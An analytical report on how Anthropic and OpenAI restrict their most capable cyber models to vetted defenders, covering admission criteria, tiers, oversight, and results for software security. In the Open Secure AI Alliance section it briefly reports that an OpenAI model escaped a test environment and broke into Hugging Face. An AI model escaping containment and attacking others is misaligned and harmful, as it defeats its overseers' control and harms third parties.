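# Private coalitions that control access to dangerous AI models: legitimacy, admission, public oversight and exit

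## What are these coalitions, and who decides within them?

Since early 2026, two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have supplied their most capable models for finding and exploiting software flaws only to users they approve. Anthropic began in April with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, but not the public, access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber as part of a wider cybersecurity initiative called Daybreak. Both companies justify the restriction on grounds of public safety, because a model that helps a bank find a flaw in its own software would also help a thief find it. But software flaws affect hospitals, power companies and governments everywhere, and almost none of them had a part in deciding who would get the models first. This has led to a dispute about legitimacy, which is the right to make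 decisions that bind or affect others, as distinct from the power to make them.

A restricted model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer gives only to approved users. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An access programme is the set of rules and procedures a developer uses to approve users, and its admission criteria are the conditions they must meet. "Coalition" is a looser term for any named group of organisations that share a restricted model or a security task, whether or not they make decisions jointly. Much of the argument about Glasswing is about whether its members make decisions jointly.

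### One flaw, two uses

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. OpenBSD is an operating system known for unusually careful security, and firewalls and other critical infrastructure run on it. Anthropic's staff found the flaw with Mythos Preview and reported it to the maintainers, who patched it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes it only after a fix or a deadline. For many flaws that still awaited a fix, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are published, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic already had them.

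An attacker who finds the flaw first has a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and can crash firewalls at will until someone else notices. Until they find the flaw, attacker and defender do the same work with the same tool. An ability that serves both attack and protection in this way is called a dual-use capability.

Finding a weakness is only half of an attack, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates it from building an exploit, which means working out the precise inputs that use the weakness to cause a crash or take control of the machine. The ability to build exploits mattered more to Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from the company's research team, describes the model's skill at turning flaws into complete chains of attack as a primary motivation for using Glasswing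 instead of a general release.

Disabling a model's ability to write exploits while keeping its ability to find flaws would also hinder defenders. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and worth an engineer's time, and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, build exploits for a living. The wording of a request also reveals little about the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a maintainer preparing a patch or from someone who has copied the code and wants to break in. A filter strict enough to stop the intruder will also obstruct the maintainer.

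Every access programme in this field therefore has the developer check who is asking, not only what they ask. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Some could also be open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot control access. If that forecast is right, a restriction gives defenders little more than a head start, and its value depends heavily on who gets that head start and what they do with it.

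### Earlier forms of the idea

Developers withheld models for safety reasons before these coalitions existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages, gave some research partners early access, and published the full model that November. This set a pattern in which a developer judges its own model dangerous, picks some outsiders to see it early and decides by itself when to end the restriction. The stakes were lower with GPT-2, and the restriction lasted nine months.

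In 2025 researchers proposed a version of this idea for cybersecurity, which they called differential access. They said developers asked how criminals might misuse a capability but seldom asked which defenders could safely use it. The researchers argued that if developers refused everyone, attackers could still use open-weight models slightly behind the frontier, steal a better model or, if they worked for a capable state, build their own. Defenders who obey the rules would then face AI-assisted attacks without AI-assisted defences.

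They proposed three approaches, from most to least open. Under "promote access", for low-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model widely and may even subsidise its adoption. Under "manage access", for riskier capabilities, the developer verifies identities, controls which functions each user gets and monitors what they do. "Deny by default" reserves the riskiest capabilities for a few strictly vetted users, or in the extreme case for the developer and governments alone. Which approach applies to a given defender depends on how dangerous the model is, how securely the defender could handle it and how much others depend on that defender. A supplier of widely used software or an operator of critical infrastructure might get access where a small business would not. One of the sample schemes, in which a developer convenes a small trusted group of "keystone defenders" to reduce vulnerabilities,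 looks a lot like Glasswing, which came a year later.

The proposal was mainly a guide for developers on how to choose defenders well, and it mostly assumed that the choice was the developers' to make.

### Project Glasswing

The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos model in March, when a draft blog post describing it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities became public by accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, *Fortune*). Shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11 per cent after *Fortune* reported on the post.

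The official launch followed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Most of these make operating systems, chips, network equipment, cloud services or security products. JPMorganChase is a bank, and the Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. The stated purpose was defensive. Partners would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, test compiled programs and run penetration tests.

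Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, valued at its own prices. That would be about $2 million for each of some 50 organisations if split evenly, though nothing indicates that it will be. Once the credits run out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). Reading a code base of ten million tokens once would cost $250 at the input rate. A bank can easily afford that, but many passes could strain a volunteer maintainer's budget. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to open-source security through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, and invited maintainers to apply for access by a separate route.

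On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. They came from more than 15 countries and filled gaps in the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a loose criterion, but Anthropic made the estimates itself and did not publish the individual figures.

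The same notice acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. A hand-picked group cannot grow to that size, and over the summer Anthropic moved towards a different way of granting access. A week after the notice, it released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class that passes some high-risk questions to an older model, and offered Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. The US government suspended access to both models later that month. In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5's cyber capabilities to more defenders through security firms' products and set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's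 computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. On 6 October, Anthropic launched an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams apply under published requirements, and said that existing Glasswing members would move into the highest of its three tiers.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Unlike Glasswing's model, OpenAI's new GPT-5.3-Codex was not limited to partners. Its safeguards refused plainly malicious requests and flagged suspicious activity, but they also hindered legitimate security work. The pilot was meant to reduce this problem for users who verified their identity, and research teams could get access to more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits.

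On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. This variant is a restricted model in the full sense, and OpenAI at first gave it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might limit use by customers who wanted no record kept, because it could not see what they were doing. Three days later it named the first participating organisations, a mixture of security researchers, software security groups and large companies (Tarre, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, 2026). Neither the February nor the April announcement gives a separate token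 price to compare with Anthropic's.

Daybreak, which came in May, is partly a product and partly an access programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* describes software that builds a model of likely threats from a company's code, traces realistic routes of attack and tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment. On 22 June OpenAI released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders as part of Daybreak, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI also opened a partner programme that lets security firms build GPT-5.5, with trusted access, into what they sell. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks among the initial partners.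 A bank that buys from one of these partners may benefit from the model without applying to OpenAI for access.

By October, OpenAI was offering, on its *Daybreak* web page, $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. That is ten times Anthropic's original commitment, though the same caveat about what credits are worth applies.

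OpenAI presents its approach as a matter of principle, writing in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised objective criteria, identity checks and more automation in place of manual choices. This differs from hand-picking a group of 50, at least for the lower levels of access. But OpenAI wrote the rules that the automatic checks apply, and it still vets applicants for the most permissive models.

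### Lists, joint bodies and tool-sharing alliances

Words like "partner", "alliance" and "coalition" are used for three arrangements that work quite differently inside. The first is a developer's list of approved customers. The second is a body whose members decide together. The third is an alliance that shares tools and research but controls no restricted model.

Glasswing belongs with the lists. Anthropic's launch announcement mentions no vote, charter or board, and neither does its June notice. In both documents, Anthropic selects the organisations, sets the security requirements and undertakes to report publicly on the results. In return, the partners are to share information and good practice with one another as far as they are able. Before the June expansion, Anthropic spent several weeks in what it calls close collaboration with partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers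 and the US government. This consultation was useful, but neither document shows that the partners voted on the newcomers.

A private contract could give a partner the right to be consulted, or even a veto, and these documents cannot rule that out. The outside evidence suggests that people who wanted something from Glasswing went to Anthropic for it. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the project's rules on sharing findings amid this and similar pressure. According to Axios, organisations that wanted access spent two months lobbying Anthropic. The partners still have some power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud platforms through which participants reach the model, and that position lets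 them influence decisions without a vote. But this kind of influence is not recorded, and organisations outside the group have no way to appeal to it.

Anthropic seems to have regarded the arrangement as provisional. At the launch it suggested that in the medium term an independent third-party body, joining private and public organisations, "might be the ideal home" for such work. Six months later the members moved instead to Anthropic's own *Cyber Verification Program*. In the program's help article, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. It reviews applications for the top tier in collaboration with the US government, so the government has gained a role in admission but the members have not.

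OpenAI's programmes have the same structure. Its announcements describe OpenAI's own verification, tiers and terms of use, but no body that has defenders as members.

The nearest thing to a joint body is Akrites, which coordinates repairs to open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 25 June 2026, with founders including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Rust Foundation and Vodafone. Before Akrites, several organisations might find the same flaw in a project and overwhelm its maintainer with duplicate reports and conflicting patches. Akrites has one shared incident response team and one disclosure process, and as a last resort it will maintain critical packages that have no active maintainer. The founders contribute engineers, expertise and money. The launch release contains no voting rules, so it is unclear how much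 the members decide jointly, but none of the AI developers owns Akrites. It has no say over who receives Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the developers still choose who may use those models to look for flaws.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, and by October it listed more than 100 partners. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, its purpose is to develop and share open models and tools for defence. NVIDIA contributed models and a framework for making AI agents easier to test and audit, Hugging Face contributed a safe file format for model weights, and Microsoft contributed a system that uses several AI agents to find and prove bugs. Anyone can use an open tool, so nobody needs to be admitted to get access, unlike with Glasswing. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI,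 Anthropic and Google were not among the founding members.

The alliance also makes a case against gatekeeping. Its founding example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI then disclosed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped a test environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). NVIDIA concludes that defenders need tools they can run without anyone's permission. NVIDIA also sells the chips that open models run on, which is a reason to discount its view a little. The incident is stronger evidence, because safeguards that could not distinguish a legitimate defender from an attacker blocked its work during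 an emergency. A better access programme might have prevented this, if Hugging Face had enrolled in time.

Two older groups also belong with the tool-sharing alliances. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry nonprofit. It supports safety research and gives its members a channel for exchanging information about threats and weaknesses, but each member still decides whether to release its own models. The Coalition for Secure AI was founded in July 2024 under OASIS, a nonprofit that oversees open-source projects, and does not approve anyone for access to restricted models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the coalition's founders.

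The coalitions are easy to confuse because their memberships overlap heavily. Cisco is a Glasswing launch partner, an initial Daybreak partner, a founder of Akrites and a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance. It is an approved customer in Glasswing and Daybreak, helps run a shared task in Akrites, and shares code in the alliance. Only Glasswing and Daybreak involve a restricted model, and in those programs Anthropic or OpenAI decides who else gets in.

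### Timeline

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages.
- **2025:** Researchers propose differential access for cyber defenders.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations.
- **14 April 2026:** OpenAI extends its programme to thousands of individuals and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber.
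- **May 2026:** OpenAI announces Daybreak. Anthropic changes Glasswing's rules on sharing findings.
- **2 June 2026:** Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing.
- **25 June 2026:** The Linux Foundation announces Akrites.
- **27 July 2026:** NVIDIA and its partners launch the Open Secure AI Alliance.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic opens its enlarged Cyber Verification Program and begins to move Glasswing members into it.

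## Who is admitted, and by what criteria?

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic published only a few sentences about the organisations it was looking for. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were taking applications under written rules. Both sets of rules included tiers, and Anthropic's also listed the evidence it accepted. Neither company promises to admit an applicant who meets every listed condition.

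### How Anthropic picked the Glasswing members

The main test was how much damage an attack on the applicant's software would do. In June, Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some organisations presumably got in below that figure, and Anthropic didn't explain how. It also didn't say whether the 100 million are users of the software or anyone the disruption would affect.

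This test measures the software, not the size of its owner. Two volunteers who maintain a compression library could pass if the library runs on every phone, while a large regional hospital would probably fail. This makes sense because when a vendor fixes a flaw, all its customers can get the fix, but a hospital usually can't repair the software in its scanners even if it finds the flaw. Many of the June entrants were vendors in this sense, companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on.

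Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model. Otherwise, a thief could take over a poorly secured member's account and use the model. Anthropic didn't list the requirements in its June notice, so applicants couldn't use the notice to prepare. In August it was still adding members, now in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the intended members as protectors of critically important infrastructure that meet "strict security control requirements", but it doesn't list the requirements either.

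Outsiders can't check the results either. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Its launch announcement named eleven partners, about one in eighteen of the roughly 200 members it had by June. Some secrecy is defensible, because a full list would show attackers whose accounts were worth stealing. A count of members by sector and country would reveal much less and still let outsiders see which sectors and countries were missing, but Anthropic gave only the number of countries and some of the industries.

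With so little information available, organisations tried to reach the company directly. Axios reported two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying, as security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure scrambled for access to frontier models. The vendors had a commercial motive. Axios observed that competitive advantage in security had long come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also came from access to models. A vendor whose rival can scan customers' code with Mythos may lose those customers, however good its own engineers are.

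Lobbying tends to favour organisations that already know someone at the company. No public evidence shows that lobbying won anyone a place in Glasswing, but such evidence would be hard to find because Glasswing has unnamed members and unlisted requirements.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The enlarged Cyber Verification Program replaces this kind of selection with applications from customers. Before October the program had a single level of access and covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, so a freelance researcher can apply for a class of model that about 50 organisations received in April. The tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards allow.

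Defense Access covers the everyday work of a security team, such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can both apply, and there is no default limit on the number of users. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, including penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply for it, and each can enrol up to 75 people from the team named in the application.

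Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and is for teams that run high-risk tests on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to carry out such tests and describe what they can't do with Red Team Access, so a power company doesn't qualify just by running a grid. The US government takes part in the review. Even at this level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

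Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires evidence of competence, and the kind of evidence depends on the applicant. An established penetration-testing firm needs only one item in its own name. It can be a recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), a listing as an authority that assigns CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, or a testing accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm with none of these can supply four things together:

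- a business registration that goes back a year or more;
- a public description of the testing it sells;
- two or more testers who hold certificates in offensive security;
- one document from the past 12 months that shows client work, which can be a client's reference, a redacted test report or a redacted statement of work.

An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to test them, must provide more evidence. It must prove that the company runs a security programme, for example with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a scheme that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders to report flaws. It must also name its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and demonstrate its skill through certifications, public work or a redacted report. Government teams don't have to prove that they have a security programme. Anthropic prefers evidence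 it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Organisations also attest to security controls. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it also requires phishing-resistant authentication and bans long-lived keys. Red Team Access requires company-domain accounts, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. An attestation is only the applicant's word, though Anthropic's systems enforce part of it. For example, a Red Team workspace in Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until an administrator turns API keys off, but no setting can confirm that a firm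 ran background checks.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and by default people review safety flags from its automated systems. An organisation that already has an exemption from retention can keep it, but only for internal work. Retention is a real drawback for security teams, whose prompts may contain details of unfixed flaws in their own systems. But it gives Anthropic a chance of catching an approved user who later turns to crime, which no check at admission can do.

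Approval covers an organisation's own systems, along with independent research into flaws. Each service or product for clients needs a separate approval. Anthropic explained in August that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone has direct access to the model, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a specific output such as a patch or an alert. It therefore accepts applications for managed services, in which a security firm's staff run the model and the customer gets reviewed results. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model.

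Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, on a client service in about one week and on Red Team Access in two weeks. Red Team reviews have taken longer because of high demand, and Specialized Access has no target time. An applicant for a higher tier who qualifies for a lower tier gets the lower tier while the review continues.

A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if something has changed or the evidence is stronger. The program's published procedure includes no appeal to a different reviewer or to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also doesn't commit to explaining refusals, so an applicant may unknowingly repeat a mistake when reapplying.

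### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as penetration testing and exploit development. The table compares OpenAI's late-2026 rules with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak |
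|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, with some exceptions; minimum age 18 |
| Checks on individuals | Photo ID, possibly a selfie | Identity check, paid plan and a physical security key |
| Organisations | All three tiers, depending on the plan | Blue or Red; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Evidence for offensive work | Set lists for each type of applicant | Broad factors; no list of accepted documents |
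| User limits | 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | No published number |
| Security controls for offensive work | Phishing-resistant login, controlled devices, background checks and others | Single sign-on; by default, approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Data retention | Required, with exemptions for internal use | Zero retention needs a separate request |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Outside Daybreak; separate partner programme |
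| Target decision time | Two days, two weeks or none, by tier | None published |
| After a refusal | New application after seven days | For individuals, another attempt if the verification system offers one |

Individuals applying to OpenAI must register two secure sign-in methods, one of which must be a physical key of a certified type. OpenAI names two models of key that it won't accept. It also says that completing the security setup and identity check does not guarantee approval.

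OpenAI gives organisations much less detail. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, lists two requirements for joining: filling in the form accurately and being willing to answer further questions. Any honest applicant could meet both. The verification company Persona then contacts the organisation for a business check, after which OpenAI conducts "internal eligibility and suitability checks", according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

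OpenAI says its decisions about access depend on factors including identity and trust verification, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. It publishes no thresholds or weights for these factors. It says a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access.

Blue users also get the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest general models in OpenAI's guide. Only Red approval brings fewer refusals on these models, and individuals can't apply for it. A lone researcher can ask Anthropic for a Mythos model with eased safeguards, but can't apply for the equivalent on OpenAI's newest models. This is odd, because OpenAI objected in April to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

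Neither programme gives biologists additional access. Anthropic leaves its biology safeguards on in every tier, so a security team with Specialized Access would get the same refusals to questions about pathogens as any other user. OpenAI also keeps its other safeguards on after approval. Neither company's cyber rules include conditions under which a life scientist could qualify, and the evidence the companies ask for would be of little use in vetting one. A CVE credit shows that someone can find software flaws, but not that they can handle a dangerous virus safely. Verification in the life sciences would need its own evidence, perhaps from the institution that oversees the laboratory.

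### A small firm applies to test a hospital

Suppose a penetration-testing firm was registered 14 months ago and employs two certified testers. It has just signed a contract to test a hospital's network and wants to use a Mythos model for the job.

The firm first has to choose a tier, and the right one isn't entirely clear. Anthropic places penetration testing under Red Team Access but the testing of critical infrastructure under Specialized Access, and many people would call a hospital critical infrastructure. An ordinary test of one hospital probably belongs under Red Team Access, because Anthropic's examples for the higher tier are systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, whose failure would spread far beyond one institution. The firm would also struggle to get Specialized Access, since it would have to show what it can't do with Red Team Access. It must apply from an Enterprise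 or developer console account, because Anthropic's other plans offer only Defense Access.

If the firm has a recent CVE credit in its own name, it needs no other evidence of competence. If it has neither that credit nor an accreditation, it needs the four items for smaller firms. Its registration meets the requirement with two months to spare. Its two testers meet the minimum of two if their certificates are in offensive security rather than a field such as network administration.

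The firm must still satisfy the other two items. It needs a public description of its services, perhaps on a website, and a document from recent client work. If the hospital is its first client, a redacted statement of work from the new contract may serve. It must also attest to the security controls, which in a very small firm may mean paying someone to run background checks on the founders. If it does all this, it fits Anthropic's description of an eligible small firm, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee approval.

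Red Team Access alone wouldn't let the firm use the model on the hospital's systems, because it covers only the firm's own systems and independent research. To test customers' systems, the firm has to register its testing as a managed service, explain who operates the model and what the customer receives, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Its own staff must run the model and give the hospital only reviewed findings. The approval is for the service, so the firm probably wouldn't need a new one for a second hospital. The hospital can't simply apply in the firm's place, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

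If Anthropic met its targets, the firm would wait about three weeks, two for Red Team Access and then about one more for the service. It might get Defense Access within two days and could register the service then, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that approval would later extend to offensive work. Even with every approval, the firm could not test the hospital's network with a denial-of-service attack. It should also keep patient records out of its prompts and warn the hospital about data retention, because Anthropic offers zero retention only for internal use.

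The same firm would probably fail to get access from OpenAI. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they have explicit permission to test, but it excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use, and a paid test of a hospital's systems looks like such a service. OpenAI directs that work to its Daybreak Partner Program. Moon's August list of partners includes Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Sophos, and a firm with two testers can't learn from the Daybreak rules what it would need to join them. The hospital could apply to Daybreak itself, but that would help only if it employs people who can do the testing, and it hired the firm because it wanted outsiders.

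### How good are the criteria?

Anthropic's rules have become much more public since April. A Glasswing candidate knew roughly what kind of organisation Anthropic wanted, but could not find the security requirements in Anthropic's announcements. An applicant for Red Team Access can now read which certificates count and how old a client reference may be. OpenAI is equally specific about account security for individuals, but not about its requirements for organisations. It also warns that Daybreak isn't available in every region, but its troubleshooting guide doesn't list the regions.

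Outsiders can't always predict admission from the published criteria. A legitimate applicant for Defense Access can be fairly confident of getting in. A firm applying for Red Team Access can tell when it has too little evidence, but can't be sure when it has enough. Specialized Access is even harder to predict, because Anthropic and the US government review each case in depth. With OpenAI, an organisation could satisfy everything on the form and still not know whether to expect admission. Given the criterion "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", one reviewer could favour a large bank over a small utility, and another could do the reverse.

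The companies have a reason to keep some discretion. If meeting the listed criteria guaranteed admission, a criminal group or an intelligence service could get in by registering a company, waiting a year, putting two people through certification and buying a small contract from a friendly client. This risk is a good reason not to approve applicants automatically, but it does little to justify keeping the criteria secret. Anthropic publishes its list and keeps the right to refuse applicants, and OpenAI could do the same for organisations.

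Both companies do badly at giving reasons for their decisions. When an individual fails verification, OpenAI states that its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported having Daybreak Blue for more than a month, losing it through a technical fault, verifying again at OpenAI's request and then getting a "definitive eligibility result" of ineligible. This is one person's account, but OpenAI has acknowledged such a fault and apologised for it. Perhaps the first approval was a mistake or the requirements had changed in between, but the user had no way to find out.

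It is reasonable not to explain how a check detects forged documents, because that would help forgers, but this reason doesn't justify refusing to tell a firm that its client reference is 13 months old.

Whether the criteria favour large applicants depends on the programme. Anthropic's separate list for smaller firms does help them, and one CVE credit costs far less than an accreditation. But a lone tester can't get Red Team Access at all, and a firm in its first year needs a credit or accreditation to qualify. OpenAI's contract terms are harder on small firms. A customer must cover third-party claims arising from any use of its credentials that breaches the programme's terms, without the usual limits on its liability. On that wording, a customer might have to pay for whatever a thief did with its stolen credentials, and a bank could survive such a claim more easily than a small firm could.

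OpenAI's early choices also leaned towards big companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stresses the breadth of the first participants, from open-source teams to large enterprises, but the list in VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* consists mostly of large American banks and technology firms. The subsidies OpenAI announced in September favor smaller organizations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises cheaper access along with training and technical support, which matter to a small water utility that would pass the checks but has nobody to run the model.

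Admission also seems to favour Western applicants somewhat, though the evidence for this is weaker. Two of Anthropic's example accreditations, CHECK and FedRAMP, belong to British and American government schemes. According to DigitalToday, OpenAI's version for governments began with the United States and Canada, and South Korea and Japan joined later. But CVE credits and FIRST membership are open to firms almost anywhere, so a testing firm in Nairobi could realistically meet Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access. The same firm may have to start an application with OpenAI to find out whether Daybreak is available in Kenya.

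## Has restricted access made software safer?

Anthropic's argument for restricting Mythos depends on timing. In August Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a "window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Restricting access makes software safer only if defenders repair software during that window and attackers have no comparable tool until it ends. If both happened, Anthropic would also have a stronger claim to decide who gets access.

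Finding software flaws makes users safer only after someone confirms that the flaws are real, the maintainers receive reports and release patches, and users install them. Until then, the finder holds a list of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to a thief.

### Finding flaws

The evidence is strongest for the first step, finding flaws. Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

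Anthropic chose these examples and gave no breakdown of the 10,000, but the Mozilla result can be compared with an earlier one. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic doesn't say how much time or computing the second search took, so some of the gain may come from a bigger effort. Opus 4.6 was also generally available, so defenders outside Glasswing could already find many serious flaws, and the benefit of restricted access is only what Mythos added to that.

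### Checking and reporting them

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and this is the part of the work that outsiders can follow in detail. Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard, along with a ledger that lists a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The table shows the figures as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
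| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 | 1.7% |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, which shows that the models rarely report bugs that don't exist. But the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so the figure doesn't measure how many are new flaws worth fixing.

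The models also overrate severity. As of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4 per cent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Anthropic doesn't say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the model did, and reviewers would agree with it at the same rate, there would still be about 6,000 serious ones.

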